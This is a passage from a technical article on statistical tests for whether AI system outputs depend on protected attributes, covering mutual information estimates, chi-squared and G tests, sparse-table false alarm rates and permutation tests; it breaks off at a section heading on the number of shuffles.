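# Testing whether AI outputs depend on protected attributes: mutual information, copula measures and false alarm rates on large datasets

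## Independence, mutual information and false alarms

Group fairness is the idea that an AI system should treat demographic groups alike in some measurable respect. Its simplest statistical version, the independence criterion, requires the system's output R to be statistically independent of a protected attribute A, so that a person's group gives no information about the output that person receives. R is whatever the system returns for a record, such as a loan decision, a risk score or a paragraph of text. A is a characteristic on which the output should not depend, such as sex, race or age. For yes-or-no decisions, most authors call this criterion demographic parity or statistical parity.

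Mutual information (MI) measures dependence and equals zero exactly when two variables are independent, so auditors can use it to check the independence criterion. However, they can only estimate MI from a finite set of records, and the estimate is usually above zero even when the system satisfies the criterion perfectly. Auditors therefore need a rule for how large an estimate must be to count as evidence of dependence, and the rule has to keep false alarms rare on datasets of thousands or millions of records.

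### The criterion in a table of counts

Suppose a lender's system decides 1,000 applications, half of them from each of two groups, and approves a quarter of each half.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Refused | 375 | 375 | 750 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Independence means that p(r,a) = p(r) p(a) for every combination of output and group. Approvals in group 1 make up 0.125 of all records, which equals the overall approval share (0.25) times the share of group 1 (0.5). Refusals in group 1 make up 0.375, which equals 0.75 × 0.5. In a two-by-two table, equal approval rates and independence are the same condition. When the output has more than two values or is a continuous score, independence requires the whole distribution of outputs to match across groups, not only the average.

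A departure from independence may come from the model, its training data or the mix of people who apply, and detecting it does not show which of these is the cause or whether the difference is justified. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018) point out in *Fairness in Supervised Learning* that even a predictor that is always right violates demographic parity if the true outcome depends on the group. Some other criteria require independence only among people who share the same true outcome, and conditional mutual information measures departures from this.

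### The formula and its scale

MI compares each joint probability with the product of the two separate ones and adds up the logarithms of the ratios, weighted by the joint probability:

I(R;A) = Σ p(r,a) ln [ p(r,a) / ( p(r) p(a) ) ]

MI is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2. One bit is about 0.693 nats. In the table above, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the MI is 0. MI is never negative, and it is 0 only if every ratio is 1.

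Now let the approval rates be 30% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The joint shares become 0.15 and 0.10 for the approvals and 0.35 and 0.40 for the refusals, while the products stay at 0.125 and 0.375:

0.15 ln 1.2 + 0.10 ln 0.8 + 0.35 ln 0.933 + 0.40 ln 1.067 ≈ 0.0067 nats

A ten-percentage-point gap in loan approvals would worry most auditors, but it can correspond to a mutual information (MI) of only 0.0067, which looks negligible. For small gaps, MI grows roughly with the square of the gap, so halving the gap divides the MI by about four.

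Some authors report normalised MI, partly because its scale is easier to read. Normalised MI is MI divided by an entropy, and it runs from 0 to 1. The entropy of a variable, −Σ p ln p, measures the uncertainty about its value and is an upper limit on the MI. Authors use different divisors. In the example, dividing by the entropy of the protected attribute (0.693) gives 0.0097, dividing by the entropy of the output (0.562) gives 0.0119, and dividing by the geometric mean of the two gives 0.0107. All three versions appear in the fairness literature, so a normalised value is hard to interpret without its formula.

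### True value, estimate and test

The calculation above assumed known probabilities, but an auditor has only counts. The plug-in estimate uses the same formula with the observed shares in place of the true probabilities. Those shares also form a probability distribution, so the estimate, like the true MI, cannot be negative. When the true MI is zero, sampling error can therefore push the estimate only upward.

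The mutual information estimate is exactly zero only if the observed rates are equal. With 500 records per group and a true approval rate of 25% in both, the observed rates are equal in about 3 samples in 100, and the estimate is positive in the rest. With 50,000 records per group, the estimates are much closer to zero, but the observed rates are equal in only about 3 samples in 1,000. *Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026), a pathology paper, gives a similar example. If 18% of cells are positive at every distance from a boundary, a finite sample may still show 15%, 21%, 17% and 20% in successive distance bins, and these chance differences make the estimate positive.

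The average excess is approximately (r−1)(s−1)/(2n) for a table with r rows, s columns and n records, as Bâ (2026) derives in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*. With two outputs and 1,000 records, that is 0.0005 nats for two groups and 0.0035 nats for eight.

A test sets a critical value above which the auditor no longer attributes the estimate to chance. To find this value, the auditor starts from a null hypothesis, here that R and A are independent, works out how the estimate would vary from sample to sample if that were true, and chooses a value it would seldom exceed. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, or false alarm. The level of the test is the highest type I error rate it is meant to allow, usually 5%. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of an estimate at least as large as the observed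 one. At a level of 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

For the lender's 1,000 records the 5% critical value is about 0.0019 nats. Three possible results of the audit look like this:

| Approved in group 1 (of 500) | Approved in group 2 (of 500) | Plug-in estimate (nats) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 0 | 1 |
| 130 | 120 | 0.00027 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 100 | 0.0067 | 0.00025 |

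Only the last result justifies rejecting independence. An auditor who treated any positive estimate as evidence of dependence would also flag 130 approvals against 120, and would flag about 97% of samples from a system whose outputs are independent of the attribute.

The opposite mistake is to miss a dependence that exists. A test's power is the probability that it detects the dependence, and it depends on both the size of the dependence and the number of records. If the true approval rates are 27.5% and 22.5%, the 5% test has a power of about 45% on 1,000 records and more than 99.9% on 10,000. A failure to reject independence on the smaller dataset is therefore weak evidence of independence. With a million records, the critical value drops to about 0.000002 nats, and an observed gap of 0.2 percentage points is enough to reject. If the true gap is that size, the rejection is correct, but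 few auditors would act on such a small difference. These figures assume that the records are independent draws, which is doubtful when a deployed system stores several records per user.

### Mutual information in fairness research

Fairness researchers first used MI mainly as a quantity to reduce during training. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) separates direct prejudice, where a model uses the protected attribute itself, from indirect prejudice, where the output depends on the attribute through other features, as when an address stands in for race. Its "prejudice index" measures indirect prejudice with an MI estimate in nats, normalised by the geometric mean of the entropies of the output and the attribute. The paper adds this index to the objective of a logistic regression with a weight η, so that a larger η reduces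 dependence but lowers accuracy.

The test used 16,281 census records to predict high income, with sex as the protected attribute. Moving from plain logistic regression to η = 30 reduced the normalised index from 0.052 to 0.017 and accuracy from 0.851 to 0.769. The gap between the rates for men and women fell much more steeply, from 0.189 to 0.010. The index probably fell less because the heavily penalised model predicts a high income for hardly anyone, which reduces the entropy in the denominator and keeps the normalised value higher.

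Kamishima and colleagues report no significance test. This hardly matters for the unpenalised model, whose index is more than a hundred times the average expected by chance. It matters more for a naive Bayes classifier that Calders and Verwer had adjusted to equalise the two rates, which reached a normalised index of 0.0000036. The chance average for that many records is about 0.00003 nats, so the figure gives no sign of remaining dependence, and ranking it against other values of that size would mean ranking noise. The penalty is still available in the open-source toolkit AIF360, but only for logistic regression. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, covers that version.

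Counting cells doesn't work for a continuous score. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) instead train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the score. For each record, they take the probability that the classifier assigns to the person's actual group, divide it by that group's share of the data, and average the logarithms. If the score carries no information about the group, the classifier can do no better than predict the group shares, and the average is near zero. They then divide this average by the entropy of the attribute.

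In a simulation of 1,000 records by Steinberg and colleagues, a fair score gave a normalised value of −0.003. Shifting the scores by group gave 0.271. Scores with a different spread in each group gave 0.082, and a comparison of group averages can miss that kind of difference. The negative value arises because they evaluated the classifier on held-out records; they describe it as a numerical artefact that disappears when the same records are used for training and evaluation. The plug-in estimate of MI cannot fall below zero, but some other estimates can. An auditor who obtained +0.003 would still need to know how far chance can move the result. A companion paper by Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, turned the classifier-based estimates into training penalties. It used a least-squares classifier, which has a closed-form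 solution and so needs no iterative fitting at each training step.

In *INFOFAIR*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) extend the penalty to several attributes at once. In their example, job offers are equal between men and women and between two races, but men of one race and women of the other receive fewer offers than everyone else. Checking each attribute separately misses this disparity. They join the attributes into a single variable and penalise the MI between that variable and the output; if this MI is zero, the output is also independent of every subset of the attributes. Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*, adapt the penalty to neural networks by replacing hard decisions with predicted probabilities. They also warn that MI estimates become unstable when the data are sparse or have many dimensions.

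The most general version so far is *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026), which measures the MI between the protected attributes and a "benefit" variable that the auditor chooses. If the benefit is the output itself, zero MI gives statistical parity. If the benefit is the output only for people whose true label is positive, zero MI gives equal opportunity, and if it is whether the prediction was correct, zero MI gives equal accuracy across groups. On census data, with eight groups formed from sex, race and relationship status, a neural network trained without any penalty had MI values of 0.0037 for parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for accuracy. Monnier and colleagues compare these values directly and conclude that the network is less biased in accuracy than in parity, but they caution in a footnote that raw MI values for different fairness notions do not in general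 share a common scale.

That comparison also needs care because the estimates may partly reflect chance. If the three figures are plug-in estimates in nats from the 11,306 test records, the 5% critical value for eight groups and two outcomes is about 0.0006, and the values for parity and accuracy are well above it. Equal opportunity uses only the records with a positive label, roughly a quarter of the total, which raises the critical value to about 0.0025. Its estimate of 0.0029 is only slightly above that, even though it lies between the other two estimates. Monnier and colleagues check whether differences in rates between groups stay within a tolerance of 0.2, the largest difference the audit accepts. They do not run a significance test, and a difference well within the tolerance can still be too large to attribute to chance.

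Most of these papers likewise report an estimate but no test. That is defensible for a training penalty, which only has to fall as dependence falls, but an auditor deciding whether a system fails the criterion also needs a test.

Some fairness researchers do test for independence, often with measures other than mutual information. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) takes as its null hypothesis that predictions and protected attributes are independent, and tests this with distance correlation, using either a chi-squared approximation or random reshuffling of the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes a test based on a classifier for telling two groups apart. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Under independence the AUC is one half, and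 the test checks whether the observed AUC differs from one half by more than chance allows. The auditing tool FairTest computes p-values for mutual information itself.

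## Categorical outputs: the plug-in estimate and the likelihood-ratio test

When the output and the protected attribute are both categorical, an auditor can test for dependence by multiplying the plug-in estimate, in nats, by 2n, where n is the number of records. The result is the G statistic. If R and A are independent, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (r−1)(s−1) degrees of freedom, for a table with r rows and s columns. A chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom is the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables, so its mean is k and its variance is 2k. The critical value for G depends only on the dimensions of the table, so the auditor doesn't need to know the true approval rates or group shares.

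G is also the likelihood-ratio statistic for independence. It compares how probable the observed counts are under the best-fitting independent table and under the best-fitting table of any kind. Wilks proved the chi-squared limit for such statistics in 1938.

### Why the limit is chi-squared

Marinescu and Balcau (2025), in *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence*, start from MI itself. Let p be the true shares of the cells and p̂ the observed ones. A Taylor expansion of the MI around the true shares gives

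I(p̂) ≈ I(p) + g·(p̂ − p) + ½ (p̂ − p)ᵀ H (p̂ − p)

where g contains the first derivatives and H the second derivatives. The shares add up to 1, so the last cell (r,s) depends on the others, and the first derivative for cell (i,j) is

ln [ p(i,j) / ( p(i) p(j) ) ] − ln [ p(r,s) / ( p(r) p(s) ) ]

Under independence both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The whole first-order term vanishes, I(p) is zero as well, and only the quadratic term remains. (When the true MI is above zero, the first-order term dominates and the estimate is approximately normal.)

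By the central limit theorem, √n (p̂ − p) is approximately normal. Multiplying the quadratic term by 2n therefore gives a quadratic function of normal variables, whose distribution no longer depends on n. Marinescu and Balcau describe it in general terms, as a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. Writing out H gives the degrees of freedom. With d for the difference between an observed and a true share,

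2n I(p̂) ≈ n Σ d(i,j)² / p(i,j) − n Σ d(i)² / p(i) − n Σ d(j)² / p(j)

The sum over cells has rs − 1 degrees of freedom, the sum over row totals r − 1 and the sum over column totals s − 1. Under independence, the sums for the totals are separate components of the sum over cells, so subtracting them leaves a chi-squared variable with (rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1) = (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. Karl Pearson's 1900 test used rs − 1, and Fisher corrected it about two decades later. For five outputs and four groups, Pearson's count would raise the 5% critical value for G from 21.0 to 30.1.

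Marinescu and Balcau also worry that the test may miss departures from independence because MI is so flat near it. In their example, two opposite cells of a two-by-two table each hold a quarter of the records. Changing the other two cells from 0.25 each to 0.4 and 0.1 raises the MI to only 0.005 nats. However, the same flatness shrinks the chance fluctuations in the estimate, which are of order 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. On 1,000 records, the 5% test has about 88% power to detect this departure.

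### The link to Pearson's chi-squared test

Pearson's test uses the same chi-squared distribution with a simpler statistic. Let O be the observed count in a cell and E the expected count under independence, which is the row total times the column total divided by n. Pearson's statistic is Σ (O − E)²/E, and G is 2 Σ O ln(O/E). Alenazi (2020), in *A Monte Carlo comparison of categorical tests of independence*, sets out the connection. Put O = E + d, where d is now a difference in counts, and use ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2:

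G = 2 Σ (E + d) ln(1 + d/E) ≈ 2 Σ d + Σ d²/E

The differences add up to zero, which leaves Pearson's statistic. For the lender with 150 approvals in one group and 100 in the other, G is 13.40 and Pearson's statistic is 13.33.

Marinescu and Balcau conjectured that their quadratic term, evaluated at the observed totals, equals Pearson's statistic exactly, and checked this numerically and symbolically. The three-sum formula above proves it, because if the expansion starts from the product of the observed row and column shares, the deviations of the totals are zero and the remaining sum is Pearson's statistic.

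### The upward bias and the Miller-Madow correction

Dividing the mean of G by 2n gives the average excess already mentioned, (r−1)(s−1)/(2n) nats. Bâ reaches it by a route that does not assume independence. MI equals the entropy of the output plus the entropy of the attribute minus the entropy of the pair. The plug-in entropy of a variable with k categories is too low by about (k−1)/(2n), because sampling error makes the observed shares look more uneven than the true ones. The pair has rs categories, so its entropy falls short by the most, and subtracting it pushes the MI up:

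−(r−1)/(2n) − (s−1)/(2n) + (rs−1)/(2n) = (r−1)(s−1)/(2n)

The Miller-Madow correction, which dates from the 1950s, subtracts this amount from the estimate. The correction can matter a great deal for estimation. In Bâ's example, a motor insurance portfolio has three age classes, four claim classes and a true MI of 0.0097 nats. On 100 records, the plug-in estimate is too high by about 0.03 nats on average, three times the true MI.

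*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) penalises a plug-in estimate of conditional MI during training, and describes the estimate's upward bias as an advantage because it tends to make the estimate cautious. An auditor running a test, however, has to choose a critical value that accounts for the bias.

### A table with five outputs and four groups

Suppose a system sorts people into five categories and the auditor compares four groups. The table has 4 × 3 = 12 degrees of freedom, and the 5% critical value for G is 21.03. With 1,000 records, the average estimate under independence is 12/2,000 = 0.006 nats, and the critical value for the estimate is 21.03/2,000 ≈ 0.0105 nats. With a million records, these values fall to 0.000006 and 0.0000105 nats.

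An estimate of 0.008 nats on 1,000 records gives G = 16 and a p-value of 0.19. The Miller-Madow correction reduces the estimate to 0.002 nats, but the auditor can't tell from this value alone whether it is more than chance would produce. The correction subtracts 0.006 from every estimate and leaves their spread unchanged. If R and A are independent, the corrected estimate is above zero in about 45% of samples, so an auditor who treated any positive value as evidence of dependence would raise a false alarm that often. Comparing the corrected estimate with the uncorrected critical value of 0.0105 makes the test too strict. The false alarm rate drops to about 0.1%, and the test loses much of its power.

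When the correction lowers the estimate, the critical value has to be lowered with it, which leaves the decision unchanged. Bâ proves this equivalence, but the same paper recommends the corrected estimate as a way to avoid false positives. The equivalence is a better guide than that recommendation.

Confusing bits with nats is another avoidable error. *Joint, Renyi-Stallis Entropies and Mutual Information and Asymptotic Limits* (Ba, Lo and Seck, 2019) quotes an approximation, in bits, for the estimate under independence, with a mean of (r−1)(s−1)/(2n ln 2). An auditor whose software reports bits must multiply the estimate by ln 2 before computing G. Skipping this step raises the false alarm rate in this example from 5% to about 27%.

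Some auditors may prefer a fixed cut-off, such as 0.01 nats, because it is simple. Its false alarm rate is the probability that a chi-squared variable exceeds 0.02n, which depends heavily on the size of the table and the number of records:

| Table | Degrees of freedom | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 outputs, 2 groups | 1 | 0.2% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
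| 5 outputs, 4 groups | 12 | 62% | 6.7% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10 outputs, 5 groups | 36 | above 99.9% | 99% | 30% | below 0.01% |

For five outputs and four groups, the cut-off of 0.01 nats happens to work tolerably at 1,000 records. On large datasets it almost never raises a false alarm, but it also misses dependence that matters. The lender's ten-point gap in approval rates corresponds to 0.0067 nats, so the cut-off would miss it even with a million records.

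### Why a large dataset can still have a sparse table

The chi-squared limit relies on the count in each cell being approximately normal, which fails when the expected count is small. The expected count is n times the share of the output times the share of the group. If one group makes up 1 in 1,000 records and the system returns a particular output for 1 in 1,000 records, the expected count in the cell for that group and output is 1 in a dataset of a million records.

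Textbooks give different rules for how small the expected counts can be before the approximation becomes unreliable. Berrett and Samworth (2021), in *USP*, quote one that requires every expected count to be at least 5, and another that allows up to 20% of them to be below 5 as long as none is below 1. Their table of 300 survey respondents satisfies only the more lenient rule.

Berrett and Samworth also prove that no number of records, n, is large enough to make the chi-squared approximation accurate for every table. They take a two-by-two table in which a rare output and a rare group are independent and each has a share of λ/√n. The expected count in the rare cell stays at λ² as n grows. The count in that cell tends to a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, and neither statistic has a chi-squared limit. With an expected count of 1, their formulas give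 limiting false alarm rates of 8.0% for Pearson's test and 1.9% for G at a nominal level of 5%. With an expected count of 2, the rates are 5.3% and 15.2%. G's rate rises because an empty rare cell is enough to reject independence once its expected count exceeds 1.92.

For any fixed distribution, the false alarm rate approaches 5% as n grows, but how quickly depends on the rarest categories. *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (2023) proves that the power of both tests can tend to zero in some settings where n is more than large enough for a better test.

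Collecting more records may not fill the table, because a system with thousands of possible outputs keeps producing new ones. In the extreme case, every record has a different text as its output, so the output identifies the record and therefore the group. The plug-in MI then equals the entropy of the attribute, which for four equal groups is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats, whether or not the system treats the groups alike. G is 2.77n, while the chi-squared distribution has a mean of about 3n, so the test never rejects, however large the dataset. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts about 1.5 nats, which makes the estimate negative.

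This also happens in real applications. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, applied several corrections to the same tables. In well-filled tables, the Miller-Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. In sparse tables, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some MI estimates down to −3.2 bits. Those estimates were obviously wrong because MI cannot be negative, but the other corrections failed without any such sign of error.

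### Measured false alarm rates

Zhang (2019), in *Non-Parametric Estimation of Information-Theoretic Quantities in Entropic Perspective*, measured false alarm rates in a table with 10 equally common rows and 15 columns (126 degrees of freedom). The most common column was 15 times as frequent as the rarest. For each sample size n, Zhang simulated 50,000 independent datasets and tested them at a nominal 5% level. Pearson's test needs non-empty rows and columns, so Zhang merged those with fewer than five records before running it. Zhang ran the likelihood-ratio test (G) both with and without this merging.

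| n | Smallest expected count before merging | G | G after merging | Pearson after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 400 | 0.33 | 17.9% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 11.9% | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 4.2 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| 15,000 | 12.5 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

G rejects too rarely in the sparsest tables and far too often in moderately sparse ones. Even at 6,000 records, where every expected count is at least 5, its false alarm rate was 6.1%. An MI estimate with much less bias than the plug-in can still make a considerably worse test. Zhang also tested one such estimate, using a chi-squared limit derived for it, and its false alarm rate was 99.9% at n = 100 and 15.5% at n = 1,000.

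How much each cell contributes to the statistics explains most of this pattern. If a cell's count is Poisson with mean E, its term in Pearson's statistic averages exactly 1, however small E is. Its term in G averages about 1.14 when E is 1 or 2, but only about 0.78 when E is 0.25. Many cells with expected counts of 1 or 2 therefore inflate G, and many nearly empty cells deflate it. In Pearson's statistic, the variance of a cell's term is 2 + 1/E, which becomes very large when E is close to zero, so a single record in a nearly empty cell can determine the test's result.

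Alenazi's simulations also favour Pearson's test. They covered tables from two-by-two to five-by-five, with categories drawn from binomial distributions. In the 33 settings with at most 1,000 records, Pearson's test always held its level, while G did so in only 7, usually because it rejected too often. Above 1,000 records, both tests held their level. Alenazi concludes that the rule about expected counts of at least 5 has little validity. This conclusion goes too far, because even the rarest of five categories had a share of about 6%.

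Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Normal Test for Independence via Generalized Mutual Information*, tried Pearson's test on a much more uneven table with 11 rows and 11 columns. One row and one column each hold 90% of the records, and the others hold 1% each. At a nominal level of 1%, the test gave false alarms in 21% of samples at n = 500, 14% at n = 1,000 and 8.5% at n = 2,000. Audits can easily produce such tables, since one output or group often accounts for most of the records.

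In most of these simulations, Pearson's statistic was closer than G to the chi-squared distribution, which is what matters for the false alarm rate. Marinescu and Balcau likewise report that the chi-squared approximation for G is often poor when there are fewer than five records per cell on average. Pearson's can be adequate with one record per cell or fewer, unless the table mixes very small and moderately large expected counts. Earlier, *The Two-Way Likelihood Ratio (G) Test* (2012) recommended G for small samples on the ground that Pearson's statistic is only an approximation to it, but that does not show that G is closer to the chi-squared distribution.

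G is more powerful than Pearson's test against some departures from independence. In Zhang's simulation of a weak dependence at n = 7,000, G rejected independence in 23.6% of samples, compared with 18.1% for Pearson's test. G's slightly higher false alarm rate, 5.8% against 5.0%, accounts for only part of the difference.

### Merging categories and replacing the critical value

An auditor can merge rare categories until the expected counts are large enough. The choice should depend only on the meaning of the categories or on the row and column totals, because an auditor who first looks at how the outputs split by group can pick the merging that gives the desired result. Merging never increases the true MI, so a rejection in the merged table is also evidence against independence in the full table. A failure to reject is less informative, because merging can remove dependence. Zhang and Zhang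 construct a case in which ten rare rows match ten rare columns one to one, so the variables are clearly dependent, but merging each set of ten into one category leaves a two-by-two table that is exactly independent. In a fairness audit, merging small minorities into "other" can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for.

Dropping a row or column that is empty in the sample can also cause a problem. Berrett and Samworth point out that if the category has a positive probability, the auditor is then testing a narrower hypothesis than independence.

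The alternative is to keep the table and replace the chi-squared critical value. Fisher's exact test computes the probabilities of all tables with the same row and column totals. Its false alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level, but is often well below it in two-by-two tables. A permutation test shuffles the attribute labels many times, which also preserves the totals, and compares the observed G with the shuffled values. If the records are exchangeable, its false alarm rate is at most 5% for any n and any table. Berrett and Samworth call this remedy well known but surprisingly rarely applied.

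Computing time is a weak reason to omit shuffling. Alenazi ran 4,950 tests on five-by-five tables of 10,000 records, with 999 shuffles each, in 10.7 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for Pearson's test without shuffling.

Even with a valid critical value, a test's power depends on the choice of statistic. Berrett and Samworth compared permutation versions of several tests on 100 records in a five-by-eight table, with a dependence confined to the four most common cells. Pearson's test detected the dependence in 28% of samples, G in 59%, and their own USP test, which adds up squared differences without dividing by the expected counts, in 89%. When they spread the dependence evenly over a table with equally common cells, all three tests had similar power.

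## Scores and text: nearest-neighbour and neural estimates tested by permutation

A table of counts doesn't work for continuous scores and text, but auditors can estimate MI from the distances between records or with a neural network. Unlike G, these estimates have no standard distribution, so auditors have to get the critical value by shuffling the attribute labels.

### Entropy from nearest neighbours

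For continuous variables, MI is still H(R) + H(A) − H(R,A), but each entropy is now the average of −ln of a probability density. An estimator therefore has to work out how densely the data lie around each record. Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed in 1987 to use the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. If that distance is ρ(i) for record i, a ball of volume V ρ(i)^d around the record contains k of the other n − 1 records, and the density there is roughly k divided by (n − 1) V ρ(i)^d. Here d is the number of dimensions and V the volume of a ball of radius 1. Averaging the negative logarithms gives the estimate

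H ≈ (1/n) Σ ln[ (n − 1) V ρ(i)^d ] − ψ(k)

The digamma function ψ(k) replaces ln k. It is close to ln k when k is large and lower when k is small. For k = 3 the difference is 0.18 nats, about 26 times the MI of the lender's ten-point approval gap. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) explains that ψ(k) is used because the expected logarithm of the probability inside the neighbourhood is ψ(k) − ψ(n), whatever the shape of the density. The remaining error comes from treating the density as constant within each neighbourhood.

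An auditor could estimate the three entropies separately and combine them. However, the k-th neighbour is usually much further away in the space of pairs than in the space of scores alone, so the three errors differ in size. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) notes that they are therefore unlikely to cancel. The KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, introduced in 2004, uses one distance for all three. It finds the distance from record i to its k-th neighbour in the space of pairs, taking the larger of the difference in R and the difference in A as the distance. It then counts the records that lie within this distance of record i in R alone, n_R(i), and in A alone, n_A(i). The estimate is

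I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(n) − (1/n) Σ [ ψ(n_R(i) + 1) + ψ(n_A(i) + 1) ]

With 1,000 records and k = 3, a record with 50 neighbours in R and 50 in A contributes about −0.01 nats. A record with only 20 in each contributes 1.79 nats, because its three joint neighbours are a much larger share of the records close to it in R or in A.

Kraskov and colleagues found numerically that the estimate is zero under independence, apart from chance fluctuations, for every distribution and dimension they tried. *MIC* (2008) describes the same behaviour, with simulations that typically drew a million or more datasets from a two-variable normal distribution. Neither result is a proof. Gao, Oh and Viswanath later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) that the estimator converges to the true MI as n grows, and bounded its rate of convergence.

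### A continuous score with a categorical attribute

KSG assumes that both variables have densities, but sex and race don't, and there is no natural distance between two groups. Ross adapted the estimator to this case in 2014. For each record, the method finds the distance to the k-th nearest score within the same group, and then counts how many records from any group lie within that distance, m(i). With n_a(i) for the size of the record's own group,

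I ≈ ψ(n) + ψ(k) − (1/n) Σ [ ψ(n_a(i)) + ψ(m(i)) ]

With two groups of 500 records and k = 3, m(i) is around 6 if the scores don't depend on the group, because about three records from the other group also fall within the distance. The estimate is then close to zero. If the two groups' scores don't overlap, m(i) is always 3 and the estimate is 0.69 nats, which is the entropy of the attribute and so the highest value possible.

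Some scores are partly continuous and partly discrete, such as a risk score that is exactly zero for many records. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives an estimator for these. When the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, the estimator replaces k with the number of tied records.

If the attribute is continuous, such as income, KSG applies directly. The common alternative is to cut the attribute into bins, but Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) point out in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that good bins are hard to choose and that the choice can considerably change a fairness method's results. Nearest-neighbour estimates also depend on arbitrary choices, such as the scale of the score. Replacing a score by its logarithm leaves the true MI unchanged but can change the estimate, which is one reason to use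 rank-based estimators.

### Why a fixed cut-off fails here too

The bias of a continuous estimate depends on the distribution of the data, and it can go in either direction. Li (2026), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps*, proves this for estimators that fit two densities on one part of the data, the density of R given A and the overall density of R, and then average the logarithm of their ratio over the remaining records. The proof allows A to have any distribution, including a categorical one. Given the fitted densities, the expected error of the estimate is

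(error of the overall density) − (average error of the densities given A)

where each error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a fitted distribution is from the true one. If R and A are independent, the two true densities are the same. The group densities, however, rest on fewer records each, so they usually have the larger error, and the estimate tends to fall below zero. The size of this shift depends on the smallest groups and on the method of fitting.

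KSG seems to avoid bias under independence, but its chance fluctuations are large. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* quotes a variance of order 1/n, so the typical fluctuation shrinks as 1/√n, whereas that of the plug-in estimate under independence shrinks as 1/n. Going from 10,000 records to a million therefore divides the noise in a KSG estimate by about 10, compared with 100 for a table of fixed size. The noise also depends on k and the number of dimensions. A cut-off of 0.01 nats could therefore have almost any false alarm rate, and an auditor has no equivalent of the (r−1)(s−1) degrees of freedom to calculate it.

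### The permutation guarantee

Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information*, built a test called MINT on the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimate and proved that shuffling keeps its false alarm rate at or below the stated level. The same proof applies to any other estimator.

The auditor computes the estimate on the original records, I(0), then independently shuffles the attribute labels across the records B times, recomputing the estimate after each shuffle to get I(1), …, I(B). If R and A are independent and the records are exchangeable, any given reordering of the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, so the original dataset is statistically one more shuffled dataset.

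The last step is to show that the B + 1 estimates are interchangeable as a set. Relative to any one of the shuffled datasets, the original order and the other shuffles are again independent, uniformly random shuffles, because undoing one random shuffle and applying another gives a random shuffle. Someone who saw only the B + 1 datasets therefore could not tell which one was the original. If ties are broken at random, I(0) has probability 1/(B + 1) of taking each rank from largest to smallest.

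The p-value is the share of all B + 1 estimates that are at least as large as the observed one:

p = (1 + number of shuffled estimates ≥ I(0)) / (B + 1)

If the level is q, the auditor rejects independence when p ≤ q. This requires I(0) to be among the q(B + 1) largest values. Writing ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down, the probability of that under the null hypothesis is at most

⌊q(B + 1)⌋ / (B + 1) ≤ q

The argument does not depend on n, k or the accuracy of the estimator. Bias affects the observed and shuffled estimates alike, so a poor estimator reduces power but does not cause extra false alarms. A test using Zhang's low-bias estimate would hold its 5% level if the critical value came from shuffling, even though the chi-squared test based on the same estimate raised many false alarms.

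Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) emphasise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. For example, records that an auditor draws at random without replacement from a finite log of distinct users are exchangeable but not independent. Output logs with several records per user usually violate exchangeability, and the auditor then has to shuffle whole users.

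Shuffling also simplifies the calculation. It changes which score goes with which label, but not the set of scores or the set of labels, so the estimates of H(R) and H(A) stay the same and cancel:

I(b) − I(0) = [ H(R) + H(A) − H_b(R,A) ] − [ H(R) + H(A) − H_0(R,A) ] = H_0(R,A) − H_b(R,A)

MINT therefore needs only the joint entropy, and it rejects independence when the entropy of the actual pairs is unusually low. Errors in the two separate entropies are a problem for estimation but do not affect the test. Ross's estimator simplifies in a similar way, because shuffling preserves the group sizes and so only the average of ψ(m(i)) can change.

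### How many shuffles

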